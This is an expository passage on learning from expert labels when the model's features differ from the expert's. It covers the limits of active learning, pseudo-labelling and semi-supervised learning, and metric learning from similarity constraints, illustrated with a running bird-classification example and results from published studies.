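Kääriäinen also showed that random label noise does much less damage. The learner can average out occasional errors by repeating each question and then continue halving, but repetition does not make up for a missing feature. In the worst case, an active learner is therefore hurt more by an accurate expert who uses a feature the learner lacks than by a careless expert who uses the same features as the learner.

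### Repeated questions about a missing feature

The ten birds from the previous section, seven finches and three warblers, all share a point. After enough labels, the bird model gives each of them a 70% chance of being a finch. The entropy is then 0.88 bits, and it stays there even if the ornithologist labels more such birds. Entropy sampling therefore chooses these birds over a photograph with an 80% prediction, whose entropy is 0.72 bits, even if a few labels would resolve the model's uncertainty about that photograph.

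BALD should avoid this problem once the committee members agree. If they all predict 70%, both terms in the formula equal 0.88 bits, so the information gain is zero. But networks trained on a few conflicting labels may keep disagreeing for a long time.

In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues found that neither approach avoided unlearnable examples in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a photograph, such as "what is the person wearing?". They compared eight active learning methods with random selection, using five models and four datasets. The two largest pools held 400,000 and 900,000 questions. The two smallest held 5,000 questions about sports and 4,000 about food, and each pool had only 20 possible answers. The seed set ranged from 5% to 50% of the pool, and each further batch was 10%. The answers came from the datasets' existing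 labels.

Active learning did little or no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse. One method seemed slightly better with one model on the sports questions, but not with other models. To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and recorded its confidence in the correct answer to each question throughout training. In datasets such as VQA-2, the source of the 400,000-question pool, this confidence started low and stayed low for 25–30% of the examples, which the model never learned. The active methods, including BALD and core-set selection, picked a large share of these examples early and moved to easier ones only as the hard ones ran out.

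The researchers looked at 100 random examples from the hard-to-learn part of two datasets, which all fell into a few recognisable groups. Some questions required reading text in the picture, such as "What is the first word on the black car?". Others required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a car's bonnet. Both groups are close to cases of missing features, because the models took their image features from networks built to recognise objects, which probably preserved little of what a sign or badge showed. Another group had no single right answer, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things. A better representation would not fix those questions.

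Removing the hard examples restored the benefit of selection. When Karamcheti and colleagues deleted the half of the pool that the model learned least well, active learning became two to three times as label-efficient as random selection. Deleting 25% of the pool helped less, and deleting 10% helped less still. This is good evidence that the hard examples were the cause, but deleting them isn't a practical remedy, because finding them required labels for the entire pool. The hard examples would also be different today, because current vision-language models can read text in photographs.

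### Confident errors

Uncertainty scores also miss the errors a model makes with confidence, often called unknown unknowns. Suppose every yellow bird in the seed set has a stout beak. The bird model might then give a yellow warbler, whose beak is slender, a 97% chance of "stout". The entropy is only 0.19 bits, so the photograph stays near the bottom of the ranking and the ornithologist never sees it. A committee doesn't help if all its members have learned that yellow birds have stout beaks. Mismatch makes errors like this more likely, because a model that relies on a stand-in for a missing feature can be right about most items and confidently wrong about the rest. Some systems show the expert an explanation with each query, which may expose such a shortcut, but only on the items she is asked about.

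A simple precaution is to spend part of the budget on items the model is sure about. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, did this when they trained a verifier, a language model that reads a worked solution to a mathematics problem and identifies the first wrong step. The verifier checked each solution $N$ times, and its consistency score was the share of checks that gave the most common verdict:

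$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\,\max_{\ell}\,\#\{\text{checks that gave verdict } \ell\}$$

In each round, 80% of the solutions sent to experts were ones on which the verifier had low consistency. In the first round, this meant that its most common verdict came up in fewer than a quarter of the checks, and in the second, fewer than half. The other 20% were chosen at random from the solutions on which the verifier was highly consistent, to catch its confident mistakes. Three experts examined each solution. Their label counted only if all three found the solution correct, or if at least two placed the first error within two steps of each other.

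The project collected more than 40,000 expert-annotated solutions. On a separate test of 2,202 solutions, without access to reference answers, the original model gave exactly the right verdict 61.7% of the time. Two intermediate versions scored 60.9% and 64.4%, and the final verifier scored 71.9%. Because the number of expert labels also grew and training ended with a stage of reinforcement learning, these figures don't show how much the choice of solutions contributed.

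Checking a random sample of a model's confident predictions will find common errors but may miss rare ones. If one confident prediction in 200 is wrong, having experts label 1,000 of them would reveal about five mistakes. Five examples might be enough to show that there is a problem, but are probably too few to correct it through training.

Wu and colleagues also had the experts and the verifier work from the same summary of each solution. Language models produce long reasoning full of abandoned attempts, so another model first condensed each solution into its key steps. Judgments about a solution therefore depend on the quality of its summary. When the researchers applied the verifier to another dataset, using the summaries included in that dataset, experts checked 50 of the solutions the verifier had flagged. Two were correct solutions whose summaries had introduced gaps in the logic.

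### Queries a person cannot interpret

A learner can also construct the most informative query itself instead of choosing one from a pool, for example by generating an item that lies exactly on its decision boundary. Baum and Lang tried this in 1992, with people labelling handwritten characters for a neural network. According to Settles's survey, many of the images the network generated were hybrids that contained no recognisable character. Any grid of pixel values is a valid input to the network, but people could not label these images.

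The bird model could generate an equally useless query. The point halfway between a sparrow and a heron is just a colour and a length, so the ornithologist would have no beak to look at. A blend of the two photographs would show her a beak that no real bird has. Any label she gave would reflect how she interpreted a strange picture, but the model would treat it as a fact about birds.

Constructed queries are less of a problem when an experiment supplies the answer. Settles describes a laboratory robot that designs and runs its own tests on yeast. When a person has to answer, choosing from a pool of real items avoids the problem. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* does this for questions about behaviour, selecting pairs from existing recordings instead of synthesising new ones.

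### Selection with real annotators

Real items can still be hard for people, and the ones a model is unsure about may be harder than average. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) had nine or ten crowdworkers each label 3,000 news articles by subject, 3,000 financial complaints by product and 3,000 film plots by genre. The workers could decline to answer when unsure. On average they were right about 74% of the news articles, 79% of the complaints and 57% of the film plots.

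The experiment replayed these answers to eight selection methods, one of them random. A language model called BERT started with 500 correctly labelled texts and could buy labels for texts in a pool of 2,500 over ten rounds. Each round had a budget of 100, and more accurate annotators cost more. Random selection and entropy sampling both assigned questions to annotators at random, so any consistent difference in answer quality between them should come from the texts each method chose. The share of questions that received a correct label, calculated from the paper's averages, was as follows.

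| Texts | Random selection | Entropy sampling |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 71% | 66% |
| Financial complaints | 72% | 67% |
| Film plots | 57% | 50% |

Results varied considerably between rounds, so any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but all are in the same direction. The texts the model was uncertain about seem to have been harder for the annotators too. This pattern might not appear when the expert and the model have very different representations, since an ornithologist can easily tell apart the sparrow and the dunnock that confuse the bird model. Where it does appear, uncertainty sampling produces worse labels than random selection for the same money.

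No method was best on all three sets of texts. Totakura and colleagues state that every method beat random selection significantly on the financial complaints, but their table gives a p-value of 0.47 for entropy sampling against random selection, which is no evidence of a difference. Methods that asked several annotators about the same text tended to do well. On the film plots, the best method obtained labels for only about four texts per round, with three labeled correctly, while the worst obtained labels for about 28, with 13 labeled correctly.

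Asking several people did not help when all of them disagreed with the benchmark's label, which happened for 89 news articles, 36 complaints and 16 film plots. One such article reported that currency traders had become more pessimistic about the dollar. Nine annotators labelled it business and one labelled it sport, but the benchmark's label was "world". Totakura and colleagues count this as an annotation error and suggest that the two categories overlap. It might equally be a mismatch, in which the benchmark's label depends on something other than the text, such as the section where the article appeared. In that case the annotators lack the relevant feature, and repeating the question would only make the wrong label look more certain.

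The researchers also replaced the human annotators with ten machine learning models, as earlier studies of imperfect annotators had done. On the news articles, accuracy then stayed flat or fell for most methods, and two of the methods that had exceeded 89% with human answers peaked at about 88%. Simulated mistakes were evidently not a good substitute for human mistakes.

### Choosing comparisons for preference learning

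A model can use the same scores to choose comparisons, whether the expert judges which items are similar or which of two behaviours is better. In preference learning, several reward models predict which behaviour a person will prefer, and the person compares the pairs for which the predictions differ most. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of training from human comparisons, used this method for simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation and reported that it impaired performance in some tasks.

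Later experiments with simulated control tasks also had mixed results. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), selecting queries by disagreement helped a robot arm learn some tasks, particularly opening a drawer, but made no difference to others. *LEMUR* (2026) compared random queries with the most uncertain ones from a candidate pool ten times larger and found a modest gain from the uncertain ones. The amount of behaviour each query covered mattered much more than which queries the method chose.

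Researchers still don't agree on how language models should choose which examples to ask about. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that earlier methods borrowed criteria from classical experimental design that do not suit preferences. They propose two algorithms, prove a bound on the number of labels one of them needs, and report better efficiency than existing methods on real preference datasets.

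*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached a more negative conclusion. The study used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The language model generated several responses to each prompt, and another model judged which response in a pair was better. The active method chose the prompts on which the language model's responses were most uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by that model's own probabilities. The study compared this method with random selection under the same labelling budget.

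The active method gave no consistent advantage over random selection, and each cycle of querying and updating took 181 seconds instead of 9. In one test of harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter model beat its starting version in 85% of comparisons after training on random pairs and in 66% after training on actively selected ones. However, active selection seemed to prevent some disastrous runs. With one of the other judges, a 2-billion-parameter model lost an average of 9.6 points on general ability tests after training on random pairs, and almost nothing after training on selected ones. The 9.6-point average came from three runs that varied enormously. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method and no model larger than 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

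Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that the choice of response pairs mattered a great deal, though not in the way that uncertainty sampling assumes. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models and estimated each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. They then used different selection methods to pick one pair per prompt for a language model to judge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset with DPO and measured its average improvement on four benchmarks. They also trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it separately.

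| Selection method | Gain after DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One likely best, one likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 after DPO, and below 0.02 for the reward model, as insignificant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparison was worse than random for DPO and no different for the reward model. Choosing pairs with a large expected gap in quality was better for both. With those pairs, 5,000 to 10,000 examples gave better DPO results than 60,000 random ones. Much of the gain came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which measures human preference. Random selection was far more competitive under two other training algorithms when the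 dataset was large.

Melikidze and colleagues' explanation is that a strong response paired with a weak one gives a clearer signal than two strong responses, which make an ambiguous comparison. An uncertain comparison may be best for refining an estimate of quality but still be a poor training example. Oh and colleagues also favoured pairs with a large gap, but all their responses came from the one model they were training. A pool of responses from 30 models of very different sizes probably contains much larger gaps, which could account for part of the difference between the two results.

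Language models or reward models supplied the judgments in both experiments. Their representations are probably closer to those of the model in training than a human expert's would be, so neither experiment tests selection under the kind of mismatch that arises with an ornithologist or a physician. With human judges, asking about pairs with a large predicted gap might also help by checking predictions the reward model is already confident about, which uncertainty sampling skips.

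## How a few expert labels spread to unlabelled data

Active learning still leaves most of the pool unlabelled. If an ornithologist labels 200 of 10,000 photographs, a model trained only on her labels doesn't use the other 9,800. Semi-supervised learning uses them by assuming that an item's position relative to the others in the model's representation carries information about its label.

### Three assumptions about the model's representation

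Unlabelled items can only show how the inputs are distributed, $p(x)$. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) point out in *Semi-Supervised Learning* that this is useful only if $p(x)$ carries information about $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. They describe three assumptions under which it does.

The smoothness assumption is that two points close together in a dense region should have similar labels. It follows that two distant points should also have similar labels if a path through dense regions connects them. Points separated by a sparse region may have different labels.

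The cluster assumption is that points in the same cluster probably belong to the same class, although one class may occupy several clusters. Equivalently, the boundary between classes should run through a region with few points. Chapelle and colleagues give the example of handwritten zeros and ones, where a shape on the boundary would be a very elongated zero, which people rarely write.

The manifold assumption is that the data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the feature space. For example, a photograph may have a million pixel values, but pictures of one bird turning its head differ mainly in the angle of the head. Under this assumption, an algorithm can measure distance along the surface instead of straight across the space.

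"Close", "dense" and "cluster" all refer to distances in the model's feature space. The algorithm uses only that representation, so each assumption can fail there even if it holds in the ornithologist's representation.

### Label propagation on a graph

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, apply the smoothness assumption directly. They treat every item as a node in a graph and give the link between items $i$ and $j$ the weight

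$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\sum_d \frac{(x_{id}-x_{jd})^2}{\sigma_d^2}\right)$$

where $x_{id}$ is feature $d$ of item $i$, and $\sigma_d$ sets how quickly similarity falls as that feature changes. With 1 for "stout" and 0 for "slender", the expert's labels stay fixed and every other item takes the weighted average of its neighbours' values:

$$f(j) = \frac{\sum_i w_{ij}\, f(i)}{\sum_i w_{ij}}$$

An item with a value above 0.5 gets the label "stout". The value is also the probability that a random walk along the links from that item reaches a "stout" label before a "slender" one.

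Suppose six brown birds measure 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 and 10 centimetres. The ornithologist has labelled the longest "stout" (1) and the shortest "slender" (0). The four unlabelled birds, from longest to shortest, are A, B, C and D. For simplicity, each bird is linked only to the next in length, with equal weights. The solution gives A, B, C and D the values 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Bird A's value, for instance, is the average of its neighbours' values, 1 and 0.6.

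Linking the same birds in order of beak depth keeps the labelled birds at the two ends but changes the order between them to C, A, D, B.

| Bird | Value when linked by length | Value when linked by beak depth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Given the same two correct labels, a model classifies B as stout and C as slender on one graph, and the reverse on the other. If the ornithologist separates stout from slender at the midpoint of the beak-depth scale, the model that links birds by length is wrong about both birds.

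Another correct label can make this worse. B and C are equally uncertain on the length graph, so the model could query either. Suppose it queries C and the ornithologist answers "stout". Bird B has a slender beak, but it now has "stout" labels on both sides in the chain, so its value rises from 0.6 to 1.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the graph is often poorly estimated and "does not reflect the classification goal". One of their remedies rescales the values so that each label appears in its known proportion. That would change nothing in the original six-bird example, because the length graph already splits the four birds evenly. Another remedy learns the scales $\sigma_d$ that make the predicted labels most confident on average. This can shift weight from colour to length, but it can't add beak depth. Confidence is also an unreliable guide here, since the extra label produced a completely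 confident but wrong prediction for B.

### Self-training, pseudo-labels and consistency

Self-training dates from the 1960s and needs no graph. The model trains on the expert's labels, predicts labels for the other items, and adds its confident predictions to the training set as pseudo-labels. It then trains again and repeats the process. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, write the rule for an unlabelled item $x$ as

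$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c\, p(c \mid x) \quad \text{if} \quad \max_c\, p(c \mid x) \ge \tau$$

where $c$ ranges over the possible labels and $\tau$ is a confidence threshold. A high threshold leaves few pseudo-labels to learn from, and a low one admits more mistakes.

Consistency training makes use of unlabelled items in another way, by training the model to give the same answer for altered copies of an item. *FixMatch* (2020) combined it with pseudo-labels and became one of the best-known methods in the field. The model first predicts a label from a weakly altered copy of a photograph, such as a mirror image. As *DoubleMatch* (2022) explains, only predictions above a fixed confidence threshold count. The model then trains to predict the same label from a strongly altered copy, for example one with distorted colours. The whole loss is

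$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(p_b,\; p_m(y \mid \alpha(x_b))\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big[\max q_b \ge \tau\big]\; H\big(\hat{q}_b,\; p_m(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

The first term covers $B$ labelled items $x_b$ with expert labels $p_b$, and the second covers $\mu B$ unlabelled items $u_b$. $\alpha$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the weak and strong alterations, and $p_m$ is the model's prediction. For each unlabelled item, $q_b$ is the prediction from the weakly altered copy and $\hat{q}_b$ is the resulting pseudo-label. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the prediction reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The cross-entropy $H$ is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the target label, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the unlabelled items.

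Each alteration relies on an assumption about the expert. Distorting the colours trains the model to ignore colour, which suits an ornithologist who identifies birds by their beaks but not one who uses plumage. Cropping out the beak trains the model to label birds without it.

The second term contains no expert labels, so it cannot correct a wrong pseudo-label. For example, the yellow warbler from the previous section has a slender beak, but the model gives "stout" a 97% chance. With a threshold of 95%, "stout" becomes the bird's pseudo-label. If the model makes the same prediction for the strongly altered copy, the loss is $-\ln 0.97$, or about 0.03, and training pushes the prediction from 97% towards 100%. If the ornithologist had labelled the bird "slender", the loss would have been $-\ln 0.03$, or about 3.5, and training would have pushed the prediction strongly towards "slender".

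The error can then spread. Other yellow warblers may have started at 93%, too low to receive a pseudo-label. Because their features are similar to the first bird's, their predictions rise along with its prediction. Once they pass 95%, these birds also receive wrong pseudo-labels. The threshold does not stop this because it only screens out low-confidence predictions.

### When unlabelled data lowers accuracy

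Fabio Cozman and Ira Cohen studied this problem in generative classifiers, which model how the inputs in each class are distributed. *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* (Cozman et al., 2003) showed that unlabelled data can raise the error rate even where more labelled data would lower it. In a later chapter of the book edited by Chapelle and colleagues, Cozman and Cohen use an invented example to show how this happens. The task is to predict a baby's sex from whether the mother craved chocolate and whether she gained more or less than 15 pounds.

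In the example, half the babies are boys. The mother craves chocolate in 90% of pregnancies with a boy and 20% of those with a girl. Low weight gain depends only on craving, and occurs in 20% of mothers who crave chocolate and 70% of those who don't. The best rule is therefore to predict a boy if the mother craves chocolate and a girl otherwise, which is wrong 15% of the time.

The classifier wrongly assumes that craving and weight gain are unrelated once the baby's sex is known. It already has the correct craving rates and has to estimate the rest. With enough labelled records, it correctly estimates that low weight gain occurs in 60% of pregnancies with a girl and 25% of those with a boy, and it learns the best rule despite the false assumption.

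Unlabelled records show only that craving and weight gain are linked. The classifier can model this link only through the baby's sex, so it exaggerates the difference between girls and boys. As unlabelled records increasingly outnumber labelled ones, its estimated probability of low weight gain moves towards 78% for mothers of girls and 7% for mothers of boys. These values reproduce the pattern of craving and weight gain exactly. But the classifier now predicts a girl when the mother craves chocolate and gains little weight, and its error rate rises to 22%.

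Cozman and Cohen prove the general result behind the example. If a share $s$ of the data has labels, the estimated parameters approach

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \Big( s\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(x,y \mid \theta)] + (1-s)\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(x \mid \theta)] \Big)$$

The first term measures how well the parameters fit the inputs and labels together, and the second measures how well they fit the inputs alone. If the model can represent the true distribution, the same parameters maximise both terms, and unlabelled data only make the estimates more stable. Otherwise, different parameters can maximise the two terms, and adding unlabelled data gives the second more weight. This problem is broader than the misspecification defined earlier, in which no available rule matches the expert. In the example, the best rule was available to the classifier, but unlabelled data moved it away from that rule.

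Unlabelled data can help even when the model is wrong. In another of Cozman and Cohen's examples, two features are correlated within one class, but the classifier assumes they are independent. When the correlation is 0.8, the error rate is 7.4% for a classifier fitted to labelled data and 8.1% for one fitted mostly to unlabelled data. When the correlation is −0.8, unlabelled data improve the classifier.

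Whether unlabelled data helps also depends on the number of labels. On census records, it helped a simple classifier that had 30 labels but harmed it when it had many more. With few labels, the estimates are so unstable that extra data can help even if it introduces a bias. Cozman and Cohen recommend training on the labelled data alone first, then treating any loss of accuracy from adding unlabelled data as a sign that the model's assumptions are wrong. They also suggest that the best use of unlabelled data may be to select items from it for an expert to label.

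Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, found similar harm in neural networks. They trained an image classifier on six kinds of animal, with 400 labels for each, and added unlabelled images from four classes. As more of those four classes fell outside the six, the unlabelled images helped less, and using them could be worse than leaving them out. An ornithologist's archive could easily have this problem if it includes animals other than birds. The researchers did not retune the methods for each mixture, and doing so might have reduced the harm.

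Oliver and colleagues also showed that earlier studies had compared semi-supervised methods with weak baselines. One study had reported that unlabelled data cut the error rate from 34.85% to 12.36% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 4,000 labels. When Oliver and colleagues tuned the labels-only model as much as the semi-supervised one, unlabelled data cut the error rate from 20.26% to 16.37%. The best semi-supervised method reached 13.13%. A network trained first on a large collection of labelled photographs, and then on the 4,000 labels, reached 12.09% without any unlabelled images. This pretraining did not convincingly help with photographs of house numbers, where semi-supervised learning cut the error rate from 12.83% to 5.35%.

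With few expert labels, it is hard to check which case applies. Oliver and colleagues calculate that estimating accuracy to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 labelled test items. A project with that many labels would have little need for semi-supervised learning.

### Semi-supervised learning with pretrained models

Most image classifiers now start from a network pretrained on millions of pictures. Zhang and colleagues tested whether unlabelled data still help such networks. They chose six tasks on which pretrained networks do poorly without further training, including recognising textures, grading eye disease, counting objects and judging depth in driving scenes. Each class had 1 to 80 labelled images.

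When training updated the whole network, using the labels alone matched or beat the semi-supervised methods. Zhang and colleagues suspect that noisy pseudo-labels damage what the network learned in pretraining. They also tried methods such as LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small number of added weights. This improved both the semi-supervised methods and training on labels alone. The table shows average accuracy with LoRA for two pretrained networks, CLIP and DINOv2.

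| Training method | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.7% | 56.0% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 47.6% |
| SoftMatch, a later variant | 59.7% | 50.2% |
| Self-training with one model | 54.7% | 52.9% |
| Self-training with several models | 60.5% | 61.2% |

Self-training with several models did best. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned both networks in two ways each, had the four models vote on every unlabelled image, and used the vote shares as its pseudo-label. They used every pseudo-label, regardless of confidence. The two networks learned different representations in pretraining, so each can correct some of the other's mistakes, but not those they share. Part of the gain probably comes from what the second network learned in pretraining rather than from the unlabelled images.

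The averages hide large differences between tasks. On satellite images with two labels per class, SoftMatch raised DINOv2's accuracy from 63.1% to 79.5%. On depth in driving scenes with ten labels per class, it lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 27.9%. This may be because pretraining groups pictures by what they show, which helps with classifying land, but two street scenes can look alike and still differ in depth. This explanation fits the counting task less well, because SoftMatch raised CLIP's accuracy there from 50.8% to 71.2% with 20 labels per class but lowered it from 35.2% to 29.8% with ten.

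A large pretrained model can also supply pseudo-labels before it has seen any of the expert's labels. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025) does this and treats the labels as noisy. *Unlock the Power of Unlabeled Data in Language Driving Model* (2025) uses a language model for driving to generate pseudo-labels, and checks whether the model's answers agree with each other instead of having people or a stronger model rank them. This check can remove unstable answers, but a model that consistently relies on the wrong feature would pass it.

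### Combining expert queries with pseudo-labels

Active learning and self-training can be used together, so that an expert labels the items the model is uncertain about and the model's own predictions serve as pseudo-labels for the items it is confident about. In *General Hazard Detection*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) built such a system to judge whether photographs of roads, construction sites and warehouses show a breach of safety rules. For each photograph and set of rules, a vision-language model outputs "complied", "violated" or "not applicable".

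The model answers each item twice, once from a plain prompt and once with instructions to think first and report its confidence. If the answers differ or the confidence is low, an annotator labels the item. The remaining items get the model's answer as a pseudo-label. The system then compares each pseudo-label with the nearest group of human-labelled items in the model's representation. If the pseudo-label matches that group, the system keeps or raises its confidence score. Otherwise, it lowers the score. The model trains on the human labels and the pseudo-labels, and the process repeats on new items.

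| Setting | Human labels | Pseudo-labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with human labels only, about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 1,054 | 2,946 | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| Construction | 1,362 | 2,633 | 89.8% | 90.6% |
| Warehouse | 1,246 | 2,754 | 89.6% | 83.2% |

On traffic and construction, the system came within a percentage point of full human labelling while using about a third of the human labels or fewer. Each test set had 500 items, so a percentage point is only five items. The warehouse result is odd because replacing two thirds of the human labels with the model's own predictions should not normally raise accuracy by six points. The fully labelled warehouse run may have gone badly.

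These figures don't show how much the pseudo-labels contributed, because Ng and colleagues did not train a model on the 1,054 human traffic labels alone, or on the same number chosen at random. The later rounds offer a hint. Between the second and fourth rounds on traffic, the system added 65 human labels and 1,935 pseudo-labels, and accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.2%, or seven more correct answers out of 500.

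This way of dividing the pool is risky when the expert and the model represent items differently. A confident mistake, like the one about the yellow warbler, enters the training set as a pseudo-label without an annotator seeing it. The comparison with human-labelled items may not catch the mistake, because it uses the model's distances. For example, the model places a dunnock close to sparrows, so if the ornithologist has labelled several sparrows "stout", the comparison would raise the confidence of a wrong "stout" label for the dunnock. Sending annotators a random share of the confident items, as Wu and colleagues did when training their verifier, would catch some of these errors, but annotators would have to label more items.

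## How judgments of similarity change a model's distance measure

Clusters, graphs and pseudo-labels depend on distances in the model's representation. An expert can change those distances by judging which items are alike, without having to name their classes.

### Pairs and triplets

In *Clustering with Instance-level Constraints* (2000), Wagstaff and Cardie introduced must-link constraints, which put two items in the same group, and cannot-link constraints, which put them in different groups. An algorithm can derive more constraints from these. If photograph A must link to B, and B to C, then A and C must be in the same group. If A must link to B, but B cannot link to C, then A and C must be in different groups. If A cannot link to B, and B cannot link to C, nothing follows about A and C unless there are only two groups.

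Bilenko, Basu and Mooney (2004) point out in *Integrating Constraints and Metric Learning in Semi-Supervised Clustering* that labels imply constraints, but not the other way around. Labels for ten photographs determine whether the two photographs in each of the 45 pairs belong to the same group, but constraints on all 45 pairs don't name any group. Constraints are useful when the expert doesn't know the names. For example, someone listening to a recording can often tell that the same person spoke twice without knowing who it was.

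Whether a must-link constraint is correct also depends on how fine the groups are. A house sparrow and a tree sparrow belong in the same group if birds are grouped by family, but not if they are grouped by species. The triplet "a house sparrow is more like a tree sparrow than like a heron" is true either way. *Semi-supervised Kernel Metric Learning Using Relative Comparisons* (Amid, Gionis and Ukkonen, 2016) recommends such comparisons when nobody knows how fine the true groups are.

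People also tend to be more consistent about comparisons than about ratings. McFee and Lanckriet note in *Learning Multi-modal Similarity* that someone who can't consistently decide how similar two songs are may still rank pairs of songs reliably. Wilber, Kwak and colleagues, in *Learning Concept Embeddings with Combined Human-Machine Expertise*, cite an experiment in which triplets gave the least variable judgments of the methods compared but took people the longest.

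*Semi-Supervised Constrained Clustering* (González-Almagro, Peralta and colleagues, 2023) analyses 307 clustering methods that can use these judgments as constraints. Some treat the constraints as absolute, while others allow violations but penalise them.

### Constraining the groups

The most direct approach is to leave the distances unchanged and restrict how items are grouped. *Constrained K-means Clustering with Background Knowledge* (Wagstaff, Cardie and colleagues, 2001) does this with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means starts with $k$ cluster centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats these last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

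COP-KMeans changes only the assignment step of k-means. It assigns each point to the nearest centre that would not break a constraint. If every centre would break one, the algorithm stops and returns no grouping.

Wagstaff and colleagues used COP-KMeans to find the lanes of a road from cars' GPS positions. They generated constraints from two rules. Points from one car's trip belong to the same lane unless the car changed lanes, and points at least four metres apart across the road belong to different lanes. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs of points that the algorithm correctly assigned to the same lane or to different lanes. Over 20 stretches of road, ordinary k-means averaged 58.0% and COP-KMeans 98.6%. The constraints alone settled 50.4% of the pairs.

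They also tested whether constraints improve the grouping of items that no constraint affects. For these tests they generated random constraints from known labels, 500 for tic-tac-toe and 100 for each of the other datasets.

| Dataset | All pairs, no constraints | All pairs, with constraints | Unconstrained items, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean diseases | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Edible or poisonous mushrooms | 69% | 96% | 82% |
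| Parts of speech | 58% | 87% | 70% |
| Tic-tac-toe, won or not | 51% | 92% | 56% |

On tic-tac-toe, most of the improvement came from pairs that the constraints had already settled. The constraints had little effect on other boards because the algorithm measures the distance between two boards by how many squares differ, while a win depends on three squares in a row. Wagstaff and Cardie had seen little benefit from constraints on the same data with a different clustering algorithm.

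### Changing the distance

Metric learning uses the expert's judgments to change the distances themselves. Most methods fit a Mahalanobis distance:

$$d_M(x, y) = \sqrt{(x-y)^{\top} M\,(x-y)}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the feature vectors of two items, and $M$ is a matrix that the algorithm chooses. $M$ must be positive semidefinite so that no squared distance is negative. If $M$ is the identity matrix, this is ordinary Euclidean distance. If $M$ is diagonal, its diagonal entries weight the features, as in the bird model's formula. A full matrix can also create new features from weighted sums of the old ones.

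Xing, Jordan and colleagues (2002), in *Distance Metric Learning with Application to Clustering with Side-Information*, proposed that users give examples of items they consider similar, instead of adjusting a distance by hand until the clusters look right. With $S$ for the similar pairs and $D$ for the dissimilar ones, their objective is

$$\min_{M \succeq 0} \sum_{(i,j)\in S} d_M(x_i,x_j)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{(i,j)\in D} d_M(x_i,x_j) \ge 1$$

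The objective pulls similar pairs together. Without the condition on dissimilar pairs, the algorithm could simply shrink every distance to zero.

Suppose that the model does measure beaks, and that each photograph has two coordinates, colour and beak. Photograph A is at (0, 0), B at (2, 0) and C at (0, 1). The ornithologist judges by beak, so A and B must link, and A and C cannot. Euclidean distance has this backwards, since A is 2 units from B and only 1 from C. Weights of 0.1 on the squared difference in colour and 1 on the squared difference in beak reverse the order:

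$$d(A,B) = \sqrt{0.1 \times 2^2 + 1 \times 0^2} \approx 0.63 \qquad d(A,C) = \sqrt{0.1 \times 0^2 + 1 \times 1^2} = 1$$

The new distance also applies to photographs she has not judged. Suppose photograph D is at (0, 0.4), so its beak is closer to those of A and B than to C's. The centre of A and B is at (1, 0). By Euclidean distance, D is 1.08 from that centre and 0.6 from C, so k-means would put it with C even if the algorithm had grouped the other three correctly. With the new weights, D is 0.51 from that centre and still 0.6 from C, so it joins A and B.

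Xing and colleagues' objective would go further than these weights and reduce the weight on colour to zero, because it minimises $4w_c$ subject to $\sqrt{w_b} \ge 1$, where $w_c$ and $w_b$ are the weights on colour and beak. *Distance Metric Learning vs Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, by Ghodsi, Wilkinson and Southey, gives a variant that minimises the average squared distance between similar pairs minus the average between dissimilar pairs, and requires the diagonal of $M$ to sum to 1. It also gives colour a weight of zero here. Two judgments are very little evidence that colour is irrelevant, so a distance fitted to them could easily be wrong about other birds.

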